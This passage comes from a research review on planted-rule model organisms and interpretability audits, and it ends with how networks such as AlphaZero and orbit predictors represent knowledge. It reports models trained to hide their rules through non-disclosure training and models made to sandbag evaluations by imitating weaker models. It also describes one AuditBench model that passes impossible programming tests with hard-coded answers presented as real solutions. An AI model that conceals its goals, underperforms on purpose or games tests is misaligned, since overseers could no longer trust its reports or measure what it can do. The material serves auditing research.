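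The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders changed the scores little compared with the gaps between recipes. However, the cake rule was already hard to read, so its scores had less room to vary than the submarine rule's would have had. Changing the underlying model had a less predictable effect. The recipes ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma for the food rule but quite differently for the cake rule.

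The 96 additional models may help explain why some planted rules are easy to read. A model with a planted rule, the teacher, answered prompts about the trigger's subject. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the other underlying model, the student, on those answers until it followed the rule about as often as the teacher did. They didn't select answers that showed the reaction, so a student learning the Italian-food rule saw many ordinary answers about food and a few that favoured Italian dishes.

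The oracle recovered the rule from students of trained teachers 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models that learned it directly. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of teachers trained on preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that rules are easy to recover from post-hoc models partly because the training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary writing, so it may pick up the rule without that style.

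If that is right, a narrow topic does not by itself make a rule easy to read, because half of the students also trained on only one subject. But imitation does not always hide a rule. Some students imitated an ordinary model that had received the rule as a written instruction, and the oracle did unusually well on them. Some of those students also mentioned the rule's subject where it didn't belong, which may have made them easier to read.

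Students appeal to organisers mainly because they take less compute. The researchers needed about four hours on four high-end processors for each integrated model, and about half an hour on one processor for post-hoc training. Imitating a post-hoc model trained on preference pairs produced a rule at least as hard to recover as the integrated recipe did. Imitation also works for models whose original training data is unpublished.

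### Why the two results on mixing differ

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing in even one web text for every ten synthetic documents made the topic much harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues used ten times that proportion and found no consistent effect. In eight activation oracle comparisons on OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the score in two, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to be lower for mixed models, but many of the readings were too noisy to use.

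The two studies may disagree partly because only the later one equalised the strength of the rule. The earlier study kept the amount of rule data fixed, and in the smallest Llama model, mixing weakened the planted fact as well as the trace. Part of the drop in readability may therefore have come from a weaker rule.

Szablewski and colleagues instead trained the mixed models until they expressed the rule about as often as the unmixed ones, which could have restored some of the trace. The cake model needed 2,688 preference pairs without mixing and 13,504 with it. About 6,750 of the 13,504 were about cakes, so the mixed model saw about two and a half times as many cake pairs as the unmixed one. The extra cake data cannot be the full explanation, because the mixed cake model trained on documents saw fewer cake documents than its unmixed counterpart.

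The amount of training also differed. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakens the trace. Szablewski and colleagues used 224 to 1,440 documents for their OLMo models, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study, so there may have been much less overfitting for the unrelated data to prevent.

The only rule that both studies planted with documents was the false facts about cakes. For this rule, Szablewski and colleagues' logit lens score fell only from 2.4% to 2.1% with mixing, which is within the margin of error. But their readings came from the last layer while the model processed conversations, whereas the earlier readings came from the middle layer at the start of ordinary web texts. A trace could fade in one of these places and persist in the other.

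The unrelated material for preference pairs and demonstrations came from a collection in which about 36% of the entries turned out to be duplicates. The models probably saw some of it repeatedly, so it was less varied than the researchers intended.

Neither study settles whether mixing works. The earlier one shows that mixing can remove a trace when the amount of rule data stays fixed. The later one shows that organisers cannot assume a mixed model is harder to analyse once its rule is as strong as before, so they would have to test each model.

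### When there is no earlier model

The scores so far depend on comparing the planted model with a version from before the rule was planted. Szablewski and colleagues also applied the oracle and the logit lens to the planted models alone. Without the comparison, the logit lens score for the unmixed submarine model trained on demonstrations fell from 68.7% to at most 0.02% in any layer. None of the OLMo models exceeded 0.1%.

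Removing the predecessor also made the oracle's accuracy on the food rule roughly the same for all recipes, whereas it had varied greatly between them before. A red team that tests tools with a predecessor could therefore choose a recipe because it looks harder, even though that difference disappears when analysts lack a predecessor.

The choice of predecessor also affects the results of some tools. When the planted models were compared with a sibling, a copy of OLMo that had gone through the ordinary preference stage with its data in a different order, the oracle and steering often gave similar results to before, but the logit lens results changed a great deal.

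This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to study a network trained from scratch on scientific data, which has no such predecessor. The scores obtained without a predecessor are the most relevant to that case, and they were poor with every recipe. The tools might do better on larger models, or on a rule that the model uses constantly rather than only when someone mentions food or war.

### Collateral damage

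Training can also make a planted model unrealistic by changing things other than the rule. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model the approval rule but also makes it worse at following instructions. An analyst may notice the damage and use it to find the rule, or the damage may disrupt a tool that would have worked on an undamaged model. Either outcome is weak evidence about models that learned their rules in ordinary training.

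Wang and colleagues judge a planted model by several measures of how realistic it is, as well as by the planted behaviour, and found that these measures correlated with the results of auditing the model. For the training itself, they recommend preference pairs over supervised fine-tuning. They also recommend moving the finished model's weights part of the way back towards their original values:

w_merged = w_original + α (w_planted − w_original)

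Here α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.7, the merged model keeps 70% of the change that planting made to each weight. The red team can try several values and look for one that keeps the rule while restoring most of the lost ability.

Wang and colleagues' other recommendation is not to mix in chat data, which is in tension with Minder and colleagues' advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. Minder and colleagues used web text and wanted a fainter trace of the topic, while Wang and colleagues wanted a model that otherwise works normally. A recipe can improve one of these and worsen the other, so organisers should measure both the trace and the model's general behaviour.

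In 2026, alignment researchers informally tested several public planted models and found damage that standard tests had missed. Most of the models scored well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But they followed instructions less well, predicted ordinary web text less accurately, and had less coherent preferences between options than the models they came from.

The most revealing fault was that a group of AuditBench models repeated invented names from the synthetic documents that had taught them their rules. The documents were set in a fictional world with an invented AI system and company, and one of these names appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. The researchers examined 300 of the responses that contained a name. In 41% of them, the prompt was unrelated to AI or the model's identity, and about half of those responses also stated the planted behaviour as an established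 fact.

Multiplying these figures suggests that about 3% of all responses gave away the rule for no reason. An analyst who sent 100 similar prompts would have about a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once, without asking about it or using any interpretability tool. A leak of this size could easily decide the result of a challenge, though the estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 300 and the prompts may differ from an analyst's.

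The researchers described the models as "fried". One of the models also used its private reasoning section properly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. The models' developers replied that they had deliberately trained them without reasoning, using a new conversation format, and that this probably explained the degradation. They added that their main results came from a different group of models, based on Llama. Another respondent argued that the models were still about as good at being assistants as before, and that their real fault was that the planted behaviour was too conspicuous for a test of auditing.

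The first reply explains the broken reasoning well, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would bring up a fictional company. The second is persuasive about how to describe the damage. It also makes the problem more specific for a recovery challenge, where an overly conspicuous rule would inflate the scores.

Further training may also erase planted rules more easily than knowledge from ordinary training. In another informal experiment, researchers trained a model to obey instructions hidden in encoded text, which it did in about 82% of tests. After further training on only 500 ordinary examples, it did so in about 8%. One researcher responded that this was unsurprising because the hidden behaviour did not help with the new examples. By contrast, more data of the same kind would keep reinforcing a regularity that a scientific network relies on for its predictions.

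### What a realism check should include

Not every planted model has to be realistic. *Three types of model organism* sorts models into worst-case, natural and constructed. Worst-case models make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety method. Natural models show how a behaviour could arise in realistic training. Constructed models simply contain a behaviour of interest because someone deliberately put it there. The cake, food and submarine models are constructed, but the integrated recipe moves them closer to natural ones. Checking for realism matters most when organisers want to use constructed models to predict what analysts would find in natural ones.

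Such a check should begin with the expression rate, but models with the same rate can follow different rules. For example, two food models might each recommend something Italian in 11% of their responses. The first always does so for pasta-like dishes, which make up 11% of the prompts, and never otherwise. The second has an 11% chance of doing so on any prompt about food. With one response per prompt, as in Szablewski and colleagues' measurements, the two models look the same, but a tool might easily find one rule and miss the other.

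The red team could tell these models apart by asking for two responses to each prompt. The first model would recommend Italian food both times on 11% of prompts, and the second on about 1%. For the cake rule, the red team would also need to measure the rate of each of the eight facts separately, because a model that constantly repeats one false fact can have the same overall rate as a model that occasionally uses all of them.

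Even the matched rates differ somewhat. OLMo favoured Italian food in 3.0% of responses before planting. The mixed model trained on demonstrations reached 9.2%, a rise of about 6 points, and the unmixed one trained on preference pairs reached 14.5%, a rise of about 11.5. Some of this gap is probably chance, since each rate has a margin of error of a few points, but training may have changed the second model's behaviour nearly twice as much as the first's. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal rates on the trigger prompts can still behave differently. They also didn't train the same rule at several strengths, so nobody knows how much a gap of this size would affect the tools.

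The red team should therefore test prompts just outside the trigger, such as questions about restaurant management for the food rule, as well as prompts on unrelated subjects. It should also have someone who doesn't know the rule try to guess it from ordinary responses. If that person succeeds, a white-box tool's high score is weak evidence that access to the model's internals helped.

General ability needs its own tests, covering at least instruction following, prediction of ordinary text, and whatever the model did well before planting. The red team should also read a large sample of responses to unrelated prompts and search them for names and phrases from the training data. For a network that predicts cell features instead of writing text, the equivalent would be to check its accuracy on cases the planted rule should not affect.

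Organisers can also measure a noise floor for the tools' scores, with little extra work, by marking each report against the answer keys for other rules. An analyst who reports that a model "has something to do with food" might get partial credit for both the cake rule and the Italian one, and organisers should know this before they interpret a score.

Passing all of these tests would still not prove that a model stores its rule naturally. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures of quality are only proxies for realism, and that a red team could overoptimise for them. For example, a model could follow instructions perfectly because the red team trained it on instruction tests, while its planted rule remained as artificial as before. Organisers can reduce this risk by withholding some tests from the red team until the models are finished.

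## Training a model not to reveal its rule

A planted model can behave normally in every test and still reveal its rule when an analyst asks about it. Red teams often try to prevent this with non-disclosure training, which teaches a model to follow its rule without stating it. This is the most common deliberate obfuscation in current collections of planted models. Anthropic used it on the model with a hidden objective, and every model in AuditBench was trained with some form of it.

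The usual justification for this training comes from safety research. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls a model that confesses freely unrealistic if the aim is to study models that might conceal misalignment, meaning goals or habits their developers would not want. A capable model with such a goal would have a reason to hide it. A scientific network has no such reason, so it is less clear what this kind of difficulty measures in that case.

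### How much less the models confess

Before non-disclosure training, how often a model confesses its rule depends heavily on how the red team planted it. In a blog post on the same work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on synthetic documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations. We would expect this gap, since the documents state the rule in words while the demonstrations only show it.

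Non-disclosure training takes conversations in which a model revealed its planted rule and rewrites the answers to leave the rule out. The weaker version trains the model on the rewritten answers. The stronger version also penalises the original answers, and it reduced disclosure rates to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for demonstration-trained ones.

The models still had to follow their rules. All 56 showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the unmodified model did, but this is a fairly weak test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter one to 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, requiring the behaviour to appear in more than half of the responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than in the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from larger Llama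 models, so this figure does not apply to them directly. But if a model rarely shows its rule, analysts may fail because they never see the behaviour, whether or not the model would reveal the rule when asked.

### The same behaviours in four kinds of model

AuditBench covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two copies learned it from documents and two from demonstrations. In each pair, one copy then received the weaker non-disclosure training and the other received the stronger version.

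The analyst is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the planted model, and in most runs it also has one of 12 tools. At the end it lists ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge finds the planted behaviour among them. The researchers ran the agent on every model 16 times with each tool and 16 times with chat alone.

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weaker non-disclosure training, and in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with stronger non-disclosure training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the 29-point gap must come from the training. However, it cannot be credited to non-disclosure training alone, because the planting method also differed. The two planting methods also overlap somewhat, since even the document-trained models saw 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, which both kinds of non-disclosure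 training included to stop the models from losing it.

Five of the tools are white-box: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. After stronger non-disclosure training, the agent did worse with them than with chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on demonstration-trained ones. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools lowered the score, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

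The smaller of these differences may be noise. Each score for one tool in one group rests on 224 runs, 16 for each of 14 models. If the true success rate is 25%, the standard error from luck alone could be as large as

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 224) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 points. A deficit of 3.5 or 3.8 points is therefore weak evidence that the tools did harm. The swing from a gain of almost 7 points to a deficit is harder to dismiss, and it suggests at least that the gain on easy models doesn't carry over to hard ones.

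Damage from the training may also have affected the scores. In an earlier version of AuditBench, many models with stronger non-disclosure training wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. This happened in about a fifth of the agent's transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues traced it to faulty training examples, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. They then tested three of the new models, which kept about 95% of the original Llama's instruction-following performance but still sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the collections that report only how often the planted behaviour appears, but the tests on these three models partly address that limitation.

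### Why text completion does best

The most successful tool is scaffolded text completion, a black-box method. In text completion, the model being studied continues raw text that has no chat formatting. In the scaffolded version, a separate model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, and the agent receives all the continuations at once. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall with this tool, though mostly because it did so well on document-trained models.

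Those models learned their behaviour by predicting documents about it, so a prompt that looks like the start of a document may lead them to write another. The non-disclosure training consisted of chats, which may explain why it worked less well against such prompts. The tool's high score therefore depends partly on the red team having written the rule down and trained the model on the text. If the model had learned the rule from examples alone, the tool would have much less text to recover.

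Text completion also works on models in which researchers have planted nothing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had learned at least some of the facts. On 90 questions, leaving out the chat format was again one of the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers. Showing the model examples of truthful answers and fine-tuning it on honest answers about other subjects also worked well.

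Casademunt and colleagues chose these models because artificially planted ones may be poor stand-ins for dishonesty that arises in practice. Their result suggests that at least one of AuditBench's findings also holds in a more natural case. However, this case is quite similar to AuditBench's document-trained models. A model learns facts from ordinary text and is later trained not to repeat them in chat. In both cases the model learned the knowledge as text, and the analyst only has to get the model to state it.

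### From evidence to an answer

A tool can produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they ran each tool without the agent and asked a judge, who knew the planted behaviour, whether the output revealed it or at least pointed towards it. Several tools that did well on this test helped the agent little. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had earlier compared black-box and white-box methods on models trained to keep a secret. It did not include an agent that had to decide how to use those methods, so it could not have found such a gap.

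The agent never tried the plain version of text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it had this version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which the agent then spent time investigating. Even on the easiest group of models, this tool lowered the success rate by 11 points compared with chat alone. Another tool, which supplied summaries of conversations conducted by the automated auditing program Petri, lowered the success rate by 5 points. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

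The agent also overlooked or misread evidence it already had. One model's planted rule is to answer impossible programming problems with code that returns the expected test answers, and to present that code as a real solution. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more excited as a conversation continues. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

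A better analyst might have succeeded here, unlike in Pando, where the logit lens and the autoencoder features contained almost no evidence of the rule. Organisers who record only the final answer cannot tell whether the analyst missed the evidence or there was almost none, so scoring the tool's output separately is useful. That score will probably be too high, because a judge who knows the answer sees a feature about programming competitions as strong evidence, while an analyst who doesn't know it sees one of many odd details.

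When a tool did help, the agent usually had to do further work with it. For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the useful tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model responded to people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

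For a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, by contrast, the activation oracle was very useful. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, 14 with the oracle and 15 with scaffolded text completion. Both examples come from models with the weaker non-disclosure training.

### Models that may not know their own rule

A low confession rate could mean that a model is withholding its rule or that it cannot describe it. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) argue that AuditBench models with stronger non-disclosure training "appear to have lost much of their introspective access", meaning roughly that they can no longer describe what they learned to do.

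Their evidence comes from training fresh copies of Llama on the planted models' answers to everyday requests. Copies of document-trained models with weaker non-disclosure training confessed much more often than the models they imitated. When pressed to disclose, their average confession rate was 65% at the best point in training, compared with 22% for the originals. The copies seem to have picked up knowledge of the behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it. The increase was much smaller when the original had received the stronger training. This fits the idea that the stronger training removed the model's knowledge of its own behaviour, but it could also mean that the training taught a habit of concealment that copies pick up more easily.

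Models trained on demonstrations rarely described their behaviour even before non-disclosure training, so many of them may have had little to conceal.

Other evidence suggests that most of the models retain some information about their behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights on hundreds of planted models to make each one describe what it had learned. With these weights attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. These comparison figures differ from those in the latest version of AuditBench, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% for text completion.

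It is unclear whether the models had any knowledge of their own rules before Shenoy and colleagues added the adapter weights. The adapter may have restored a blocked ability to report the rules, or it may work more like an external tool that reads the model's internals and reports on them as if it were the model. In either case, the rules could still be recovered, even though nobody could get them by asking the model without the adapter.

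The adapter often recovered a habit rather than the rule behind it. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on the open replication of Anthropic's model. Over 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 biases, up from two without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to please reward models, which was the general rule behind those biases, so an organiser would report a large improvement if they counted biases but none if they asked for the rule.

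### The sandbagging game

Non-disclosure training teaches a model not to state its rule. A red team can also hide the behaviour the rule produces, as one did in a game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute. The rule was sandbagging, or performing worse on a test than the model can. The analysts received five models and had to say which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

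Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on computer-security exercises. The red team could show that both were capable of more, because a hidden cue in the input restored their performance. The other three models were harmless decoys, two of which had odd behaviors intended to arouse suspicion. To win, the analysts had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one, and support their accusations with clear evidence.

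The table shows the analysts' estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging, in per cent. They had 160 person-hours in the first phase and another 80 in the second, and could train the models only in the second phase.

| Model | What the red team had done | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it underperform on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Made it underperform on security exercises | 93 | 49 |
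| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95 | 95 |

The analysts classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In their first report, they called Cedar the only model that should be deployed. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like those of a less capable honest model. The probabilities they reported may exaggerate the analysts' confidence, because the rules rewarded figures above 90%.

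A white-box tool had produced evidence for the right answer. The analysts trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, so the analysts didn't trust them. Human analysts can evidently have a tool-to-agent gap too, though their distrust was reasonable here because they had no good way to separate the true signal from the false one.

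Training worked better. In the second phase, the analysts fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution from a test and checked whether its score on that test jumped, as Cedar's did. They ran out of time to try this on the security exercises, where later analysis found that Oak's score would have risen by about 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

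Results from an easier trial game suggest that the red team's extra effort mattered. In 40 person-hours, the analysts caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three harmless ones. The harmless models there had no distracting habits, and at least one of the sandbaggers made obviously intentional mistakes. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because the final game changed several things at once and each game had only five models.

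The rules of the exercise let the red team train its models to defeat the black-box methods it expected, but not white-box ones. It could still add habits that might confuse the white-box methods. This is a sensible way to represent a developer who has kept its white-box tests out of training, but it also partly explains why the probes did relatively well.

### Which side an artificial model favours

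In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom, two of its authors, argue that a simple planted model could be either easier or harder to catch than a real deceptive one, so failing to catch it isn't necessarily bad news about catching real ones.

Simple models might make the analysts' job easier, because fine-tuning may create unusually strong internal representations that probes detect easily, and a single demonstration may undo artificial underperformance more easily than underperformance that serves a model's own goals. But they might also help the red team, because Cedar and Oak learned directly when to underperform, while a real sandbagging model might have to reason about it and leave traces in its written reasoning. Cedar and Oak may also have no concept of themselves as sandbagging, which would leave less for a deception probe to find.

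The trial game weakly supports this last point. One of its models was trained on the outputs of a model instructed to underperform, so it probably represented what it was doing more clearly. Several methods worked better on this model, but it was also prepared less carefully, which could explain the same result.

If the direction of the bias is unknown, the score from such a game is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what analysts could do with a real model. This weakens the argument that a tool which fails on an easy planted model would also fail in practice, because the organisers may be wrong about which models are easy.

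### What the added difficulty measures

Non-disclosure training makes sense for a safety audit because auditors may face a model that has an incentive to lie. It also stops analysts from finding the rule just by asking, much as false explanations do in Pando.

In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals became less useful after the stronger training, but this does not necessarily mean that the rule had become harder to find inside the model.

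The way the agent used those tools suggests another explanation. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations while the model processed 50 fixed questions an investigator might ask, such as "What is your goal?" Non-disclosure training changes how a model responds to these questions. It also worked directly against the two steering tools, which were meant to make the model more honest or more inclined to confess. The agent therefore used all five tools in situations where the red team had trained the model to suppress signs of the rule. The part of the network that applies the rule may have changed very little.

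A red team could test this by running the same tools on inputs that trigger the rule, before and after non-disclosure training. For the approval model, that would mean reading the activations while it decides on a request instead of while it answers a question about its policy. If the tools worked equally well both times, the training would have made the model reveal less without changing how it stores the rule. If they worked less well after the training, it would also have changed how the model stores the rule, in a way that ordinary training on data presumably would not.

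When a model isn't meant to conceal anything, as with a scientific network, a red team may be able to plant the rule by demonstration, check that asking about it fails, and skip non-disclosure training. Models trained by demonstration confessed in response to only about 9% of prompts before any such training. The red team would have to check each model separately. Even at a 9% confession rate, asking 20 times would produce at least one confession about 85% of the time if the answers were independent.

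A tool that works better than asking the model about a planted rule might still not do so for rules that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an AI agent, describes it as unclear whether such an advantage carries over from hidden behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning. Training the model not to reveal its rule adds another step that naturally learned knowledge has not gone through.

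## How scientific knowledge in models differs from a planted rule

Success on planted models is useful to a scientist only if it predicts success on networks that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have tried to extract knowledge from several such networks, trained on chess, proteins, genomes and planetary orbits, and the outcomes of these attempts are what a score on planted rules would have to predict. The work on orbits also shows that a network can predict its data very well without containing the rule that generated them. Planted-rule challenges seldom include this case.

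### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision, so it may have learned things about the game that no person knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for such knowledge. A later version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible internal representations.

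The method treats a concept as a vector, or direction, in the activations. It finds candidates by convex optimisation, which reliably reaches the best solution. The researchers then kept only the candidates that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero and that seemed new compared with human play.

Finally, four grandmasters solved chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, before and after studying examples, and their scores improved. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the network. This is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than getting used to AlphaZero's style.

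The grandmasters learned from example positions rather than from a written rule, so a judge in a planted-rule challenge would have had little to mark. The researchers also did not know beforehand what the knowledge was or where to start looking, according to the study's significance statement, which MindBlog's *An example of AI representing concepts outside the current sphere of human knowledge* (2025) reproduces.

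### Features in protein and genome models

In biology, researchers can compare what they find with databases of existing knowledge. *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of ESM-2, a protein language model trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words. Some of the resulting features matched annotations, the labels biologists have given to known parts of proteins. Others seemed coherent but matched no existing annotation, and *InterPLM* used a language model to suggest what these might represent.

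The annotations are a partial answer key. Suppose a feature is active on 200 proteins, and the database lists 190 of them as binding zinc. The other ten may also bind zinc, in which case the database is missing those annotations. Or the feature may respond to something that usually accompanies zinc binding. *InterPLM* presents filling in missing annotations as a practical use of the features, but the database alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

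A match with an annotation also shows only that the network represents a concept, not how the network uses it. In Pando, autoencoder features detected which fields a request contained, whether or not the planted rule used them. The protein researchers also used features to steer the sequences that ESM-2 generates, which is better evidence that those features influence the output.

According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the genome model Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Cowing (2026) reports in *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code* that they come from more than 100,000 species. Interpretability work on the model has found features related to DNA, RNA, proteins and whole organisms, and Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has studied how it represents the tree of life.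 In most planted models, an analyst looks for one rule on an otherwise familiar background, which isn't the case in a network like Evo 2.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both descriptions predict where a planet will go next, but Newton's also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned only to predict positions would also learn Newton's law.

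They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² > 0.9999).

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, including

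F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five did not include distance. The search did not cause this, because it recovered Newton's law from every sample when the predictions came from a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It measures what a network assumes when it has to generalise from a few examples. For the board game Othello, they took a network trained to predict moves and fine-tuned copies of it on small data sets with made-up labels. The labels depended only on the position on the board, so two games that led to the same board always had the same label. They then measured

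R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

and rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that works from the board should do well on both. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D, while one that had never seen the games scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other types of network, training on the games raised R but lowered D.

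One reason seems to be that the networks treated different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. It had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was its original task.

The five conflicting formulas are strong evidence that this network did not apply a single law of gravity to the new task. But these tests measure how a network behaves after further training, and a network could in principle represent the force in a form that fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't use.

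### How the network's design changed what it learned

The result may depend on details of the network that have little to do with physics. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. Nothing in this encoding indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86. The points of a circular orbit had become four fuzzy clouds. It is hard to see how a network could use such a map to compute a force that depends on distance.

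Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler orbits. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, which made the networks tolerate small errors in their own earlier predictions. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. They tested what each network represented with linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of activations to a chosen quantity. The table shows approximate R² values.

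| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done. A network that sees only two has to work differently. If the time Δt between positions is short,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravitational acceleration bends that path. A network given two positions can hardly make good predictions without computing something equivalent to this acceleration, so it isn't very surprising that the probe finds the force there.

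Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the two most recent positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not know this, so the restriction is a less general assumption than they suggest when they call it "simple and general". It also helped that the central body had the same mass in all their orbits. In the earlier study the masses of the stars varied, and two positions don't reveal the mass, so the same restriction would have removed information that the network needed.

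Another problem is that the probes show a quantity can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues make this point about probes in general, and it is partly why they test behaviour after fine-tuning instead.

Even so, the two studies together suggest that an answer key can misdescribe what a network learned. Suppose a red team simulates orbits with Newton's law, trains a network that takes in 100 positions, and records the law as the planted rule. An analyst who reports that the network tracks the axes of an ellipse would get no credit, although this may be the better description of the network. The organisers could not detect the problem from the network's accuracy, because the networks that took in more positions predicted orbits more accurately than the ones that seemed to represent forces. Similarly, Casper's transformer apparently memorised its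 training pairs instead of learning his rule.

The original orbit network is a more extreme case, because neither study found a compact law in it. The correct report might be that the network uses a collection of rough methods rather than a single formula. In most planted-rule challenges, every model has a rule, so that report would always be wrong. An analyst trained on such challenges might run symbolic regression on one sample, get a formula and believe it.

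### What a planted rule leaves out

Nobody trained AlphaZero, ESM-2 or Evo 2 to hide what it had learned. The difficulty of interpreting them is a side effect of their training and subject matter. Goodfire points out that a genome model is harder to prompt because people can't understand a DNA sequence at a glance, as they can text or images. An analyst can quickly think of questions to test a language model for a bias towards Italian food, but may already need a hypothesis about the biology to choose an informative DNA sequence.

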